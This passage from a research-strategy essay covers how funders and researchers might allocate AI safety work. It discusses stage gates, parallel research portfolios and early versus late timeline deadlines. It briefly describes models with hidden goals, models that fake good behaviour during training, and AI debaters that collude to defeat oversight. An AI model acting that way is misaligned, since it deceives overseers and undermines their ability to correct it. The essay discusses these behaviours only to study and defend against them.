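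*Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) provides the clearest warning, based on a survey of 120 projects that used stage gates. Projects repeatedly held to strict, objective criteria were less flexible. Inflexible projects failed to learn, especially when the surrounding technology was changing fast, and novel products then sold worse. Letting projects through a gate conditionally did not reduce the harm.

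This survey covers only projects that used gates, so it can compare strict gates with looser ones but cannot show how projects do without them. Managers may also impose stricter criteria on projects that already worry them. But Sethi and Iqbal found the most harm where projects were novel and technology changed very quickly, which is usually the case in safety research.

Other studies suggest that firms can adapt the process without losing its benefits. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development* surveyed 72 automotive engineering managers and found that companies changed their procedures to gain efficiency without giving up much novelty. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (2018) compared two successful and two unsuccessful teams, and suggests that flexibility helps teams with enough expertise to use it, while inexperienced teams need more structure.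 Four teams are too few to confirm this, but it is plausible for AI safety, where many researchers are new.

### Tolerating early failure

Science funding offers better evidence about researchers who are free to fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder that supports selected biologists for about five years at a time and usually renews them at least once. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly fund specific projects with defined deliverables and shorter review cycles.

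Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied largely on NIH grants. They dropped people with no good match in the other group and weighted the rest to make the groups similar. Their preferred estimates also subtract each scientist's earlier output. HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. It also raised the number of flops, meaning papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before, by 35%.

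HHMI reviews its scientists, but the first review is lenient. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second, and a scientist's recent achievements predicted renewal only at the second. Scientists whose appointments end receive two more years of funding while they look for other support. This fits Manso's theory that funders who want exploration should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give plenty of feedback.

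The two groups produced about the same for the first three years after appointment, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. On Ord's or Greenblatt's forecast, a five-year wait may still be acceptable. But at a constant hazard of 0.5 per year, it would have only an 8% chance of ending before the deadline, so a funder could hardly justify such a grant by the breakthroughs it might produce.

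The size of the effect is also open to doubt. According to a critique by Nintil, the HHMI scientists averaged 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group even before their appointments. Over whole careers the ratio was 2.65. Career totals include the earlier papers, so this understates any change, but much of the gap clearly existed from the start. HHMI scientists also had more money and, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, did not publish more papers per dollar. Tolerance for failure seems likely to have helped, but much less likely to have doubled the number of breakthroughs on its own.

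Nintil also discusses a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues that supports the opposite policy, which is to fund many projects and stop the unpromising ones early. The model treats the supply of projects as fixed. In practice, researchers who expect projects to be stopped early may propose only work that shows results quickly and leave out deep programmes that take longer.

The gated plan in the worked example has this problem, because it ends the programme 80% of the time. A funder can reduce the problem by guaranteeing the researchers' salaries for the full four years and using the gate only to decide what they work on. This removes much of their reason to hide bad news. It adds no cost in the example, because the calculation already assumes that the team stays together and switches to quick work.

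### A gate for an alignment agenda

Cooper's criteria are of little use for safety research, which mostly has no market. A gate for an alignment agenda should test the assumption that the rest of the work depends on. After a year, the team trying to explain why models deceive could write down predictions of when several unfamiliar models will deceive their users, and an outside group could check them. The predictions should beat a simple baseline, such as another model's guesses.

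An outside group could train some models to have a hidden goal, leave others alone, and ask the interpretability team to tell them apart. Repeating the test on models of three sizes would show whether the method gets worse as models become more capable, which matters more than its score on the smallest model. Even before that, the team could ask whether it would find the hidden goal if it knew what every part of the model's internal activity represents. If it wouldn't, better tools for reading that activity will not be enough.

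Theoretical work such as agent foundations is harder to test. The team could choose in advance a small problem that existing theory gets wrong and check whether the new ideas solve it, while someone else looks for counterexamples. Failing to solve it would be weak evidence against the ideas, since a good theory can take much longer than a year to solve anything.

The usefulness of each gate depends on how often unsound programmes pass it. The next table uses the four-year example at a hazard of 0.15, where quick work is worth 4.18. The pass rates are invented for illustration.

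| Gate | Sound programmes that pass | Unsound programmes that pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | Value of the gated plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5.61 |
| Predictions on unfamiliar models | 90% | 30% | 43% | 4.64 |
| Number of papers and demonstrations | 90% | 80% | 22% | 3.48 |

A fairly unreliable test is enough to justify the programme, but counting papers is not. A capable team can publish regularly whether or not its central idea is sound, so passing a gate based on paper counts raises the chance that the idea is sound only from 20% to 22%.

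Legible measures can also change the work itself. A team that has to show progress every year will be tempted to do the tractable parts first, which is the order Steinhardt warns against, and then to redefine the goal as whatever those parts achieve. This drift is a much greater danger than the time spent on reviews. If a gate of the middle kind in the table made the team finish six months late, the plan's value would fall from 4.64 to 4.43. If it led the team to swap the hard problem for an easier one worth half as much, the value would fall to 3.16, well below that of quick work.

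Azoulay and colleagues describe a scientist who resisted this pressure. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because they thought it almost certain to fail. He spent most of his grant on it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Scientists who ignored similar advice and failed are less likely to become examples, so this case is little evidence of how often reviewers are wrong. But it shows how a gate can fail when experts judge an untested idea by how plausible it sounds.

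Some precautions take little effort. An outside group can write the test and keep the exact models secret until the review, which makes it harder for the team to prepare only for the test. At each gate, reviewers can ask what has changed on the hardest part. At the first gate, they can accept "nothing yet" if the team can say what it ruled out. They can also record their estimate of the probability that the idea is sound and compare it with the pass mark, instead of voting on whether the team has done well. Sethi and Iqbal's results suggest using few such gates.

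Some agendas have no informative first-year test, so the funder has to judge them as all-or-nothing bets. At a hazard of 0.15, the deep programme would have to be worth 38 to match quick work if it had no gate, and 17 if a perfect test were available after a year. At a hazard of 0.5, the figures are 74 and 42. A funder with short timelines should therefore require much more value from a programme that cannot be tested early, and may benefit from first funding a few months' search for a test.

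## Running several research agendas at once

A funder can use Weitzman's rule to choose which project to try first, but the others have to wait, and the deadline may come before anyone tries them. A field can instead pursue several agendas at once, each a line of research with its own assumptions and goal. Some of that work will prove unnecessary, and the extra agendas add little protection if they all share a mistaken assumption.

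### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson argued for parallel research with the example of a new fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and extends the example. The Air Force has several designs and cannot tell which are good until it has built and flown prototypes. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months.

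The last column of the table adds a deadline with the hazard from Greenblatt's March forecast, 0.139 a year.

| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 52% |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 56% |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 59% |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 49% |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one because they raise the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. If the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, it should build three. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the strategy in the last row, where the Air Force builds another prototype only if the previous one was poor. That plan is the cheapest and the slowest, so building prototypes in parallel costs more than building them one at a time but saves time.

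*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel work most clearly when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Safety research meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only for agendas that a few months of work can usefully test.

### Five agendas with a 10% chance each

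Suppose five agendas aim at the same result. Each takes one team two years and has a 10% chance of success, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

A single team that tried the five agendas one after another would have the same 41% chance of success if it had ten years. On Ord's forecast, with a constant hazard of 0.045, five teams working in parallel have a 37% chance of success before the deadline, and the single team has 32%. On Greenblatt's forecast the chances are 31% and 20%, and at a hazard of 0.5 they are 15% and 5%. Working through the agendas one at a time doesn't save much work either, because most attempts fail. Without a deadline, the single team would still try 4.1 of the five on average.

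A field that already has five teams could also put all of them on one agenda at a time. If five teams worked five times as fast as one, this would be the better plan, because they would still complete all five agendas in two years and finish the first in under five months. Research seldom speeds up that much because it has serial depth, meaning that some steps must follow others however many people are available. On Greenblatt's figures, the pooled teams would have to work about 2.7 times as fast as a single team to match the parallel plan. That seems achievable for building a large set of tests, but much less so for developing a theory.

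### When the agendas share an assumption

Now suppose all five agendas rely on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false. They all fail if it is false, and each has a 20% chance of success if it is true. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 34%.

The gap widens as the field adds agendas. The last column of the next table is for a field that splits its agendas as evenly as possible between two such assumptions, each with its own 50% chance of being false.

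| Number of agendas | All independent | One shared assumption | Two assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 69% |

If every agenda depends on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, adding more agendas cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. Ten agendas split between two such assumptions give a better chance of success than twenty that all depend on one.

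By the same calculation, if a field already has five agendas that rely on one assumption, a sixth adds 3.3 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds. An agenda that doesn't need the assumption adds as much with only a 5% chance of success, half that of the others. Once ten agendas rely on the assumption, a 2% chance is enough to match an eleventh. A funder who ranks proposals by their individual chances of success would reject such agendas.

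### Routes to the atomic bomb

In 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had neither the material for a bomb nor a proven design. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how its leaders pursued two materials at once. Physicists knew uranium-235 fairly well, but separating it from ordinary uranium was extremely difficult. Plutonium was easy to separate chemically, but almost nothing else was known about it. The two routes were therefore likely to run into different problems.

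Scherer counts five approaches to producing the material as of May 1942, each expected to cost about $100 million. Their ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, experts ranked centrifuges among the two best methods, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant less than a year later. James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, warned that dropping methods early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

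Both routes were in trouble by the summer of 1944. The main bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another. It would work with uranium, but no separation method had enriched uranium sufficiently. The first samples of plutonium made in a reactor showed that the chain reaction would start too early in a gun, so the project had no workable design for plutonium.

The Manhattan Project recovered because it had continued work on alternatives. A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory had been studying implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core, and within two weeks Robert Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around it. The managers also added thermal diffusion, a uranium separation method they had earlier rejected, and then used the three uranium methods in sequence, each enriching the output of the one before. Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel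 projects can combine approaches, add new ones and move staff between them, as well as choose one over the others.

The Manhattan Project could pursue several approaches at once because it had President Roosevelt's full support, almost unlimited resources and many of the world's leading physicists. Its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they valued time above money. Uranium and plutonium both ended up in working bombs, so either route would have been enough, but nobody could have known that in mid-1944. The project is also a single success, so it can't show how often such a strategy works.

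### The Covid-19 vaccine portfolio

In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) modelled how many vaccine candidates governments should support, given that several could fail for the same reason. In their model, a candidate succeeds only if it avoids problems at four levels: vaccines against the virus in general, the candidate's technology (or platform), its subcategory of that technology, and the candidate itself. In August 2020 they put the chance of avoiding a problem at 90% for the first level, 80% for an established platform, 80% for a subcategory and 50% for a candidate in final trials. Multiplying these gives such a candidate a 29% chance of success. They gave messenger RNA, a platform that no approved vaccine had yet used, 60% instead of 80%, which lowers a candidate's chance to 22%.

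On these numbers, adding a second candidate from the same subcategory raises the chance of at least one success from 29% to 43%. Adding a messenger RNA candidate instead raises it slightly more, although that candidate is weaker on its own. With eight candidates in final trials, the chance is 57% if they all share an established subcategory and 82% if they are split evenly across four platforms, including messenger RNA.

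Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, pursued several approaches at once. *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020), by its leaders Slaoui and Hepburn, described a plan for two candidates on each of four vaccine platforms. The US government committed more than $18 billion before trials ended, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. The US Government Accountability Office recorded that regulators had authorised three of the programme's vaccines for emergency use by August 2021.

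The programme was affordable because delay cost far more. Ahuja and colleagues put the loss of world output at about $500 billion a month, so the programme's $18 billion was roughly one day's loss. Companies would not have spent enough on their own, because raising world capacity from two to three billion vaccine courses a year was worth an estimated $1.75 trillion to society but only about $30 billion in revenue to manufacturers. Governments therefore paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked.

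In the end, several candidates succeeded, including the messenger RNA ones, so diversification was not critical. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the chance of success or the correlation, or that the world may have been lucky. Vaccine developers also learned from trials within months which candidates worked, an advantage that safety researchers lack.

### Assumptions in alignment research

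Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that an agenda is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She thought researchers divided mainly over how closely future AI systems would resemble present ones. Those who expected a close resemblance ran experiments on existing systems, while others worked from first principles. She also saw divisions over whether to specify human preferences directly or have AI learn them, and whether to picture AI as one unified agent or many separate modules. On this view, the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for mathematical theories of agents, was useful despite being controversial, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

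*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, is a recent survey of the field. The next table shows the number of papers and posts it lists under each main heading, excluding a separate list of the companies' own outputs.

| Kind of work | Outputs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, monitoring and controlling models without looking inside them | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
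| Evaluations and attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 65 | 8% |
| Safety among many AI systems or many people | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

Almost four-fifths of the outputs fall under the first three headings, where most of the work studies current models and so relies on future models being similar. Counting outputs favours work that produces papers quickly, and the review says it mostly captures such work. A commenter found made-up titles in one of the review's entries.

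Its staffing estimate supports the same conclusion, with more than 500 people working on adjusting models during and after training, mostly at AI companies. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that only about 600 people work in all of technical AI safety, so it must leave out most of those company teams.

This concentration may be less of a problem than it looks. If the deadline comes within a few years, the systems that matter will probably resemble today's, so the assumption of similarity is safest when time is shortest. But similar systems can still share other weaknesses.

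Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques by comparing them against seven conditions in which each might fail. They are interested in defence in depth, where developers use several techniques together and a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

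Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all take few resources to use with current models. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early to fake good behaviour and tasks whose results are hardly easier to check than to produce. Using all three together might therefore protect much less than their number suggests.

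Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that became deceptive early might fool it. Together, the two techniques cover all seven conditions except the possibility that good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to new situations.

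Six of the seven techniques share that weakness, so it is a plausible real example of the shared assumption in the arithmetic. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. The Arb Research review lists two outputs for Scientist AI and 44 for sparse coding, which is just one method within interpretability. A funder who wants variety would probably gain more from agendas that don't depend on how training generalises than from another way of training current models.

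Dung and Mai's classification is exploratory and rests on their own judgement. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception. Dung and Mai also expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies might not use it even if it were safe.

### Objections to spreading out

A small field can split into teams that are too small to succeed. Suppose a team of ten has a 10% chance of success on an agenda, while a team of five has only a 2% chance. Thirty people then have a 27% chance of at least one success if they form three full teams, and 11% if they form six half-sized ones. Splitting the teams improves these odds only if a half-sized team has at least slightly more than half a full team's chance of success.

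Experienced researchers are probably a tighter limit than money. The Manhattan Project could put Nobel laureates to work, and the vaccine programme could pay companies that already had expert teams. A new safety agenda needs someone who can tell a promising result from a dead end. A funder can't quickly train such people, but it may be able to attract them from other fields, as Krakovna thought an early grant programme had helped to do.

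Agendas may also be parts of one solution instead of rival solutions. Suppose safety requires both a way to detect hidden goals and a way to remove them, and each team has a 30% chance of solving its part. Putting four teams on detection gives no chance of solving both parts, while putting two teams on each gives a 26% chance. A field should therefore cover every necessary part before it adds more teams to any one of them. The uranium methods also show that planners may not recognise at the start which approaches will fit together.

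The objection that diversification spreads effort over weak ideas is harder to answer, because anyone can claim that an implausible idea is valuable for being different. Lenfle reports that RAND's researchers found the benefit of extra parallel trials falling off quickly after three or four. How quickly it falls depends on each trial's chance of success. At 40% per trial, the fifth adds only 5 percentage points to the overall chance, compared with 40 for the first, while at 10% the fifth still adds 6.6 points, compared with 10 for the first. Running more agendas therefore makes sense when each has a low chance of success, provided that chance is not negligible. The 5% break-even figure above gives a rough standard, although few people can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance.

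Krakovna mentioned filtering proposals for quality and then choosing among the rest by lottery. Starting many agendas makes sense only if funders are willing to end some of them at a planned review point. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that research directions in the field rarely end completely and that new ones tend to be added to the old.

### Why one person can specialise

The field can pursue several agendas without individual researchers dividing their time among them, because different people can specialise in different things. Someone who spends a fifth of each week on each of five agendas may never learn any of them well enough to contribute.

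If twenty independent agendas each have a 10% chance of success, each researcher has a 90% chance of working on one that fails, but the field has an 88% chance of at least one success. Researchers who want their own project to succeed will crowd into the agendas that look most likely to work. Funders can counter this by judging researchers on how well they tested an idea, whether or not it worked.

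A researcher choosing a specialty should ask how much one more person would add to the field's chance of success. The answer may favour an agenda the researcher considers less likely to work. Personal fit can outweigh this. Someone who would be three times as productive in interpretability as in theory should usually choose interpretability, even if it is crowded. Funders and large organisations are better placed to correct the balance between agendas, because they can see many proposals at once and pay different people to work from different assumptions.

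## Whether to plan for an early or a late deadline

Researchers who specialise in an agenda are usually betting on when the deadline will come. Someone who builds a monitor for the models of 2027 will do most good if it comes soon, while someone who founds an institute will do most good if it comes late. Funders deciding how much of each kind of work to support have to consider how likely each date is and how much difference the work would make if the deadline came then.

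### Weighting each period by leverage

Leverage is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if the deadline falls in a given period. The planner should weight each period by its probability times its leverage. Suppose the deadline has a 30% chance of coming early and a 70% chance of coming late, and effort has twice the leverage if the deadline is early. The weights are then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the early period and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the late one.

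To turn these weights into shares of effort, the planner also needs to know how fast returns diminish. A common assumption is logarithmic returns, where every doubling of effort adds the same benefit. If a share x of the effort goes to the early deadline, the expected benefit is, apart from a constant,

0.6 × ln(x) + 0.7 × ln(1 − x).

At the best split, moving a little effort from one period to the other gains nothing, so 0.6/x = 0.7/(1 − x). This gives x = 0.6/1.3, or 46% for the early deadline and 54% for the late one. With logarithmic returns, the best shares are proportional to probability times leverage. If benefits grew with the square root of effort, the split would be 42% early and 58% late. If returns did not diminish, all the effort should go to the late deadline.

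A single researcher is too small a part of the field to change its split, and should compare the two periods by dividing each one's weight by the effort it already receives. If 70% of the field were planning for an early deadline, one more person would do 2.7 times as much good by planning for a late one. Leverage in the formula is defined for equal effort in both periods, so a planner who raises the early leverage because few people work on early deadlines, and then divides by current effort, counts neglect twice.

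### Greenblatt's case for early deadlines

In a reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt argued that most people in the field, or at least most of its skilled labour, should focus on short timelines, partly because he finds early dates likely. He also thinks that effort has more leverage if the deadline is early, because the problem is more neglected, the danger is greater and it is easier to see what to work on. Finally, he expects work aimed at an early deadline to be more useful if the deadline comes late than work aimed at a late deadline would be if it comes early.

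The argument from neglect is strong for ordinary research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which overlaps with AI safety, at 10 to 25% a year. If safety research grows at that rate, the field will do 8 to 15 times as much total work in the next ten years as in the next two. If returns are logarithmic, an extra year of work now therefore adds 8 to 15 times as much if the deadline is two years away as it does if the deadline is ten years away.

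Work for a late deadline can also often wait. Suppose the field stays the same size and the deadline comes in either three years or twelve, with the odds and leverage of the first example. Then 46% of all the work the field could do in twelve years should go to the early deadline, but the field can do only 25% of the twelve-year total in the first three years. Everyone should therefore work on the early deadline first and turn to the late one if the three years pass.

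This reasoning fails for work that has to start now to be ready in twelve years, such as building a new research field. It is also weaker for people who can use the time to become more productive. A researcher who spends this year on training and is 40% more productive for the following nine gains the equivalent of 3.6 years of work. Compared with such training, the advantage of early-deadline work falls from a factor of 8–15 to a factor of 2–4.

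Greenblatt's claim about risk could support planning for either an early or a late deadline. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the safety community has concentrated too much on optimistic scenarios, and that much of the risk lies in the pessimistic ones. But a high risk makes effort more valuable only if people can reduce that risk. Suppose a certain amount of research raises the odds of a good outcome by a tenth. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the research lowers it by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points if the chance is 20% and 0.9 points if it is 90%.

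Someone who expects a 50% risk with an early deadline and 20% with a late one should therefore estimate that work for an early deadline has 1.6 times the leverage of work for a late one. Someone who expects risks of 90% and 50% should estimate that it has less than half the leverage. Both agree with Greenblatt that early deadlines are more dangerous, but only the first has a reason to concentrate on them.

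The least controversial premise seems to be that work for an early deadline is easier to target. If the deadline comes in 2028, researchers already know roughly which companies will build the systems and how. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote his essay. If a project for 2035 has only an even chance of studying the right kind of system, that alone halves its leverage. This counts against detailed technical work for 2035, but hardly against training researchers, who can change topic.

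### How well the work carries over

The fourth premise can change the split more than the others. The next table uses the same odds, leverage and logarithmic returns as the first example. The first two columns show the share of its value that work aimed at one period keeps if the deadline comes in the other.

| Value early-deadline work keeps if the deadline is late | Value late-deadline work keeps if the deadline is early | Best share for early-deadline work |
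|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 46% |
| 25% | 0% | 62% |
| 50% | 0% | 92% |
| 50% | 25% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |

Almost everyone should work on the early deadline if that work keeps half its value when the deadline turns out to be late, and work for a late deadline keeps none when it turns out to be early. If both kinds of work keep half their value, the early share drops below its starting point. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore requires early-deadline work to carry over clearly better than late-deadline work.

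Planning for too early a deadline probably wastes somewhat less work than planning for too late a one. Methods for supervising AI systems would be useful in 2028 and might still be useful in 2038, whereas a programme for secondary-school students would achieve almost nothing by 2028. Forethought adds that direct work on early deadlines builds a research community, which can move to other problems if there is more time. But research tied to the current way of building models could lose nearly all its value if developers adopt another. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* also suggests that AI systems could soon finish deep work that people have started, in which case more of that work would be useful even if the deadline is early.

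Some early-deadline work could do harm later. Ord told Wiblin that he worries about safety advocates giving up their principles to appeal to whichever companies currently lead. He has also warned that the field could lose credibility if a widely publicised year passes without incident. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small. His view is plausible for a test of deception in models, but less so for a political campaign that tells voters to expect a crisis by 2028.

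No one seems to have measured how much safety research carries over to later work. A rough check would be to sample safety projects from 2020, separate those aimed at the systems of the time from those aimed at future ones, and count how many of each still influence anyone's work.

### Forethought's three scenarios

MacAskill and Taylor leave probabilities aside and ask how much leverage effort has in three scenarios, each defined by when AI research and development becomes fully automatic:

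- **By the end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely builds the system. Governments have adopted little AI, no binding international agreement exists, and capabilities then rise quickly. The safety community has plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
- **By the end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it, and other companies or a government project may have replaced today's leaders. Society has had years to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower.
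- **By the end of 2045.** The United States and China are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had two more decades to learn and grow, but may have less access to the people building the systems. Progress after automation is probably slower still, so people may have a useful period with AI workers at about human level.

They also separate two ways of doing good. One is to make an AI takeover less likely, and the other is to improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, for example by preventing someone from using AI to seize power. Forethought gives the total benefit, for a given deadline, as

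(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

P is the chance of avoiding a takeover. K is the value of the future if people avoid a takeover, on a scale where a takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. The subscript b marks the default values, and x marks the values with the extra work. The first term is the benefit from reducing takeover risk, and the second is the benefit from improving the future if there is no takeover.

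The first term multiplies the reduction in risk by K_b, so preventing a takeover is worth less if people would probably waste the future anyway. People who argue for planning for an early deadline often compare only how far the risk can be reduced, and ignore whether K_b differs between dates.

### Where the 30–50% comes from

MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the future is worth 30 to 50% more if full automation arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, assuming no takeover. In the appendix, each guesses the chance of avoiding each of four kinds of failure, then multiplies the four numbers. They assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that any of these failures makes such a future very unlikely.

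| Chance of | 2027: Taylor / MacAskill | 2035: Taylor / MacAskill | 2045: Taylor / MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
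| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Some of these figures come with an explanation. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead over other countries and, if it gets one, about a 50% chance that a tiny group then takes control. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead and, if it gets one, a 22% chance of a coup. Together these make a 24% chance of extreme concentration of power, which leaves Taylor's 76% chance of avoiding it. For 2045, Taylor puts the chance of a decisive lead at 50% for China and 35% for the United States, so the danger from China rises and the danger of an American coup falls.

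Other figures are much less well supported. Taylor calls the guesses in the other three rows "illegible", and MacAskill reports particularly low confidence in the fourth. Yet the third and fourth rows account for most of the 30 to 50%. In Taylor's estimates, moving from 2027 to 2035 improves the first row by only 5% and the third and fourth rows together by 25%. In MacAskill's, the improvements are 8% and 47%. The main text gives extreme concentration of power as the chief reason the 2027 future is worth less. That fits the table only if milder concentrations of power also explain much of the third row, as Taylor and MacAskill both suggest they might.

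The appendix also gives the product of Taylor's four figures for 2045 as 0.14, when it should be 0.157. With the correct product, Taylor's figures make the future worth 75% more in 2035 than in 2045, instead of the published 93%. The order of the three scenarios doesn't change.

MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that using a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 future the most valuable. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the calculation should still include K_b. If the early and late periods in the first example represent 2027 and 2035, and its twofold leverage counts only the reduction in takeover risk, including K_b lowers the early share of effort from 46% to 36–40%.

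### Different advice for researchers and funders

On these estimates, someone trying to prevent takeover should plan for 2027 if they could reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more in that scenario than in 2035, for example by about 1.5 percentage points instead of one. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if the deadline is near.

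Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because it takes time to build organisations and train researchers. With a later deadline, they can increase spending gradually and may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research under human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders concerned with takeover plan for dates closer to 2035. This advice fits a very large funder better than a small one, which could still find a few good projects to finish by 2027.

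For work to improve the future in other ways, they tentatively recommend planning for a late deadline, such as 2045. Such work matters only if people avoid a takeover. They think people are more likely to avoid one if the deadline is late, because the field will have grown and progress will probably be slower. However, today's models learn from human text, which may make them unusually easy to align, and they are more likely to be the ones that matter if the deadline is early.

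This last recommendation is less well supported than the others. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% with an early deadline and 80% with a late one, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case. However, MacAskill and Taylor do not know whether people could achieve the same improvement with a late deadline. People would understand the problem better by 2045, but they would probably have less influence over the projects that build advanced AI, and a moderate loss of influence would cancel the advantage.

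### Ord's case for slower work

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord accepts much of the case for planning for an early deadline. He agrees that this work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. But he disagrees with advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. Five-year projects lose some value because the deadline may come first, but he thinks this matters little if they would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

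Because research has more leverage if the deadline is early, long projects need more impact than quick ones to be worth choosing, though nowhere near ten times as much. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 if the deadline comes after five years and 3 if it comes before, while a five-year project is worth something only if the deadline comes after five years. With Ord's 20% chance of an early deadline, the long project must be worth at least 1.75 to match the quick one. With Greenblatt's 50%, it must be worth at least 4. A long project with ten times the impact is the better choice under either estimate, so the allocation depends on how many such projects exist.

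Ord's examples come from his own experience. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe described to Ord a new field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both are successes that Ord remembers. Many organisations founded with similar hopes have achieved little, and a fair estimate of the typical payoff would have to include those too.

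Late deadlines could also make new kinds of work possible. Ord thinks that, given enough time, national or international projects may replace companies as the leading AI developers, and mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters. A treaty that looks unachievable now might then become possible, but somebody would need to have worked out its details beforehand. That preparation is hard to postpone, so the argument that work for late deadlines can be done later does not apply to it.

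### Does the field already hedge enough?

In January 2026, Ord suggested debating whether effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines. In the EA Forum discussion *Propose a debate topic*, he described the community's hedge against an early deadline as "more of a full-on bet". By March he was less definite and noted that it is hard to know the whole portfolio of work.

Other people disagree about how the field misallocates its effort. A commenter on Forethought's note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* had the impression that the community significantly under-prioritises medium and long timelines. Someone replying to Ord's essay complained of nearly the opposite, that the field does too much alignment research and too little to delay the deadline, and that much research on other problems will come too late if the deadline is near. Greenblatt wants most people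 to concentrate on early deadlines, however the field currently divides its effort.

The Arb Research count gives Ord some support, since most of the work it lists studies current models. But what researchers study is only a rough guide to the deadline they expect, since someone can study today's models to build a science that will matter in 2040. The count also misses most work on policy, recruitment and training, where many of the slower projects are.

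### Reweighting the dates

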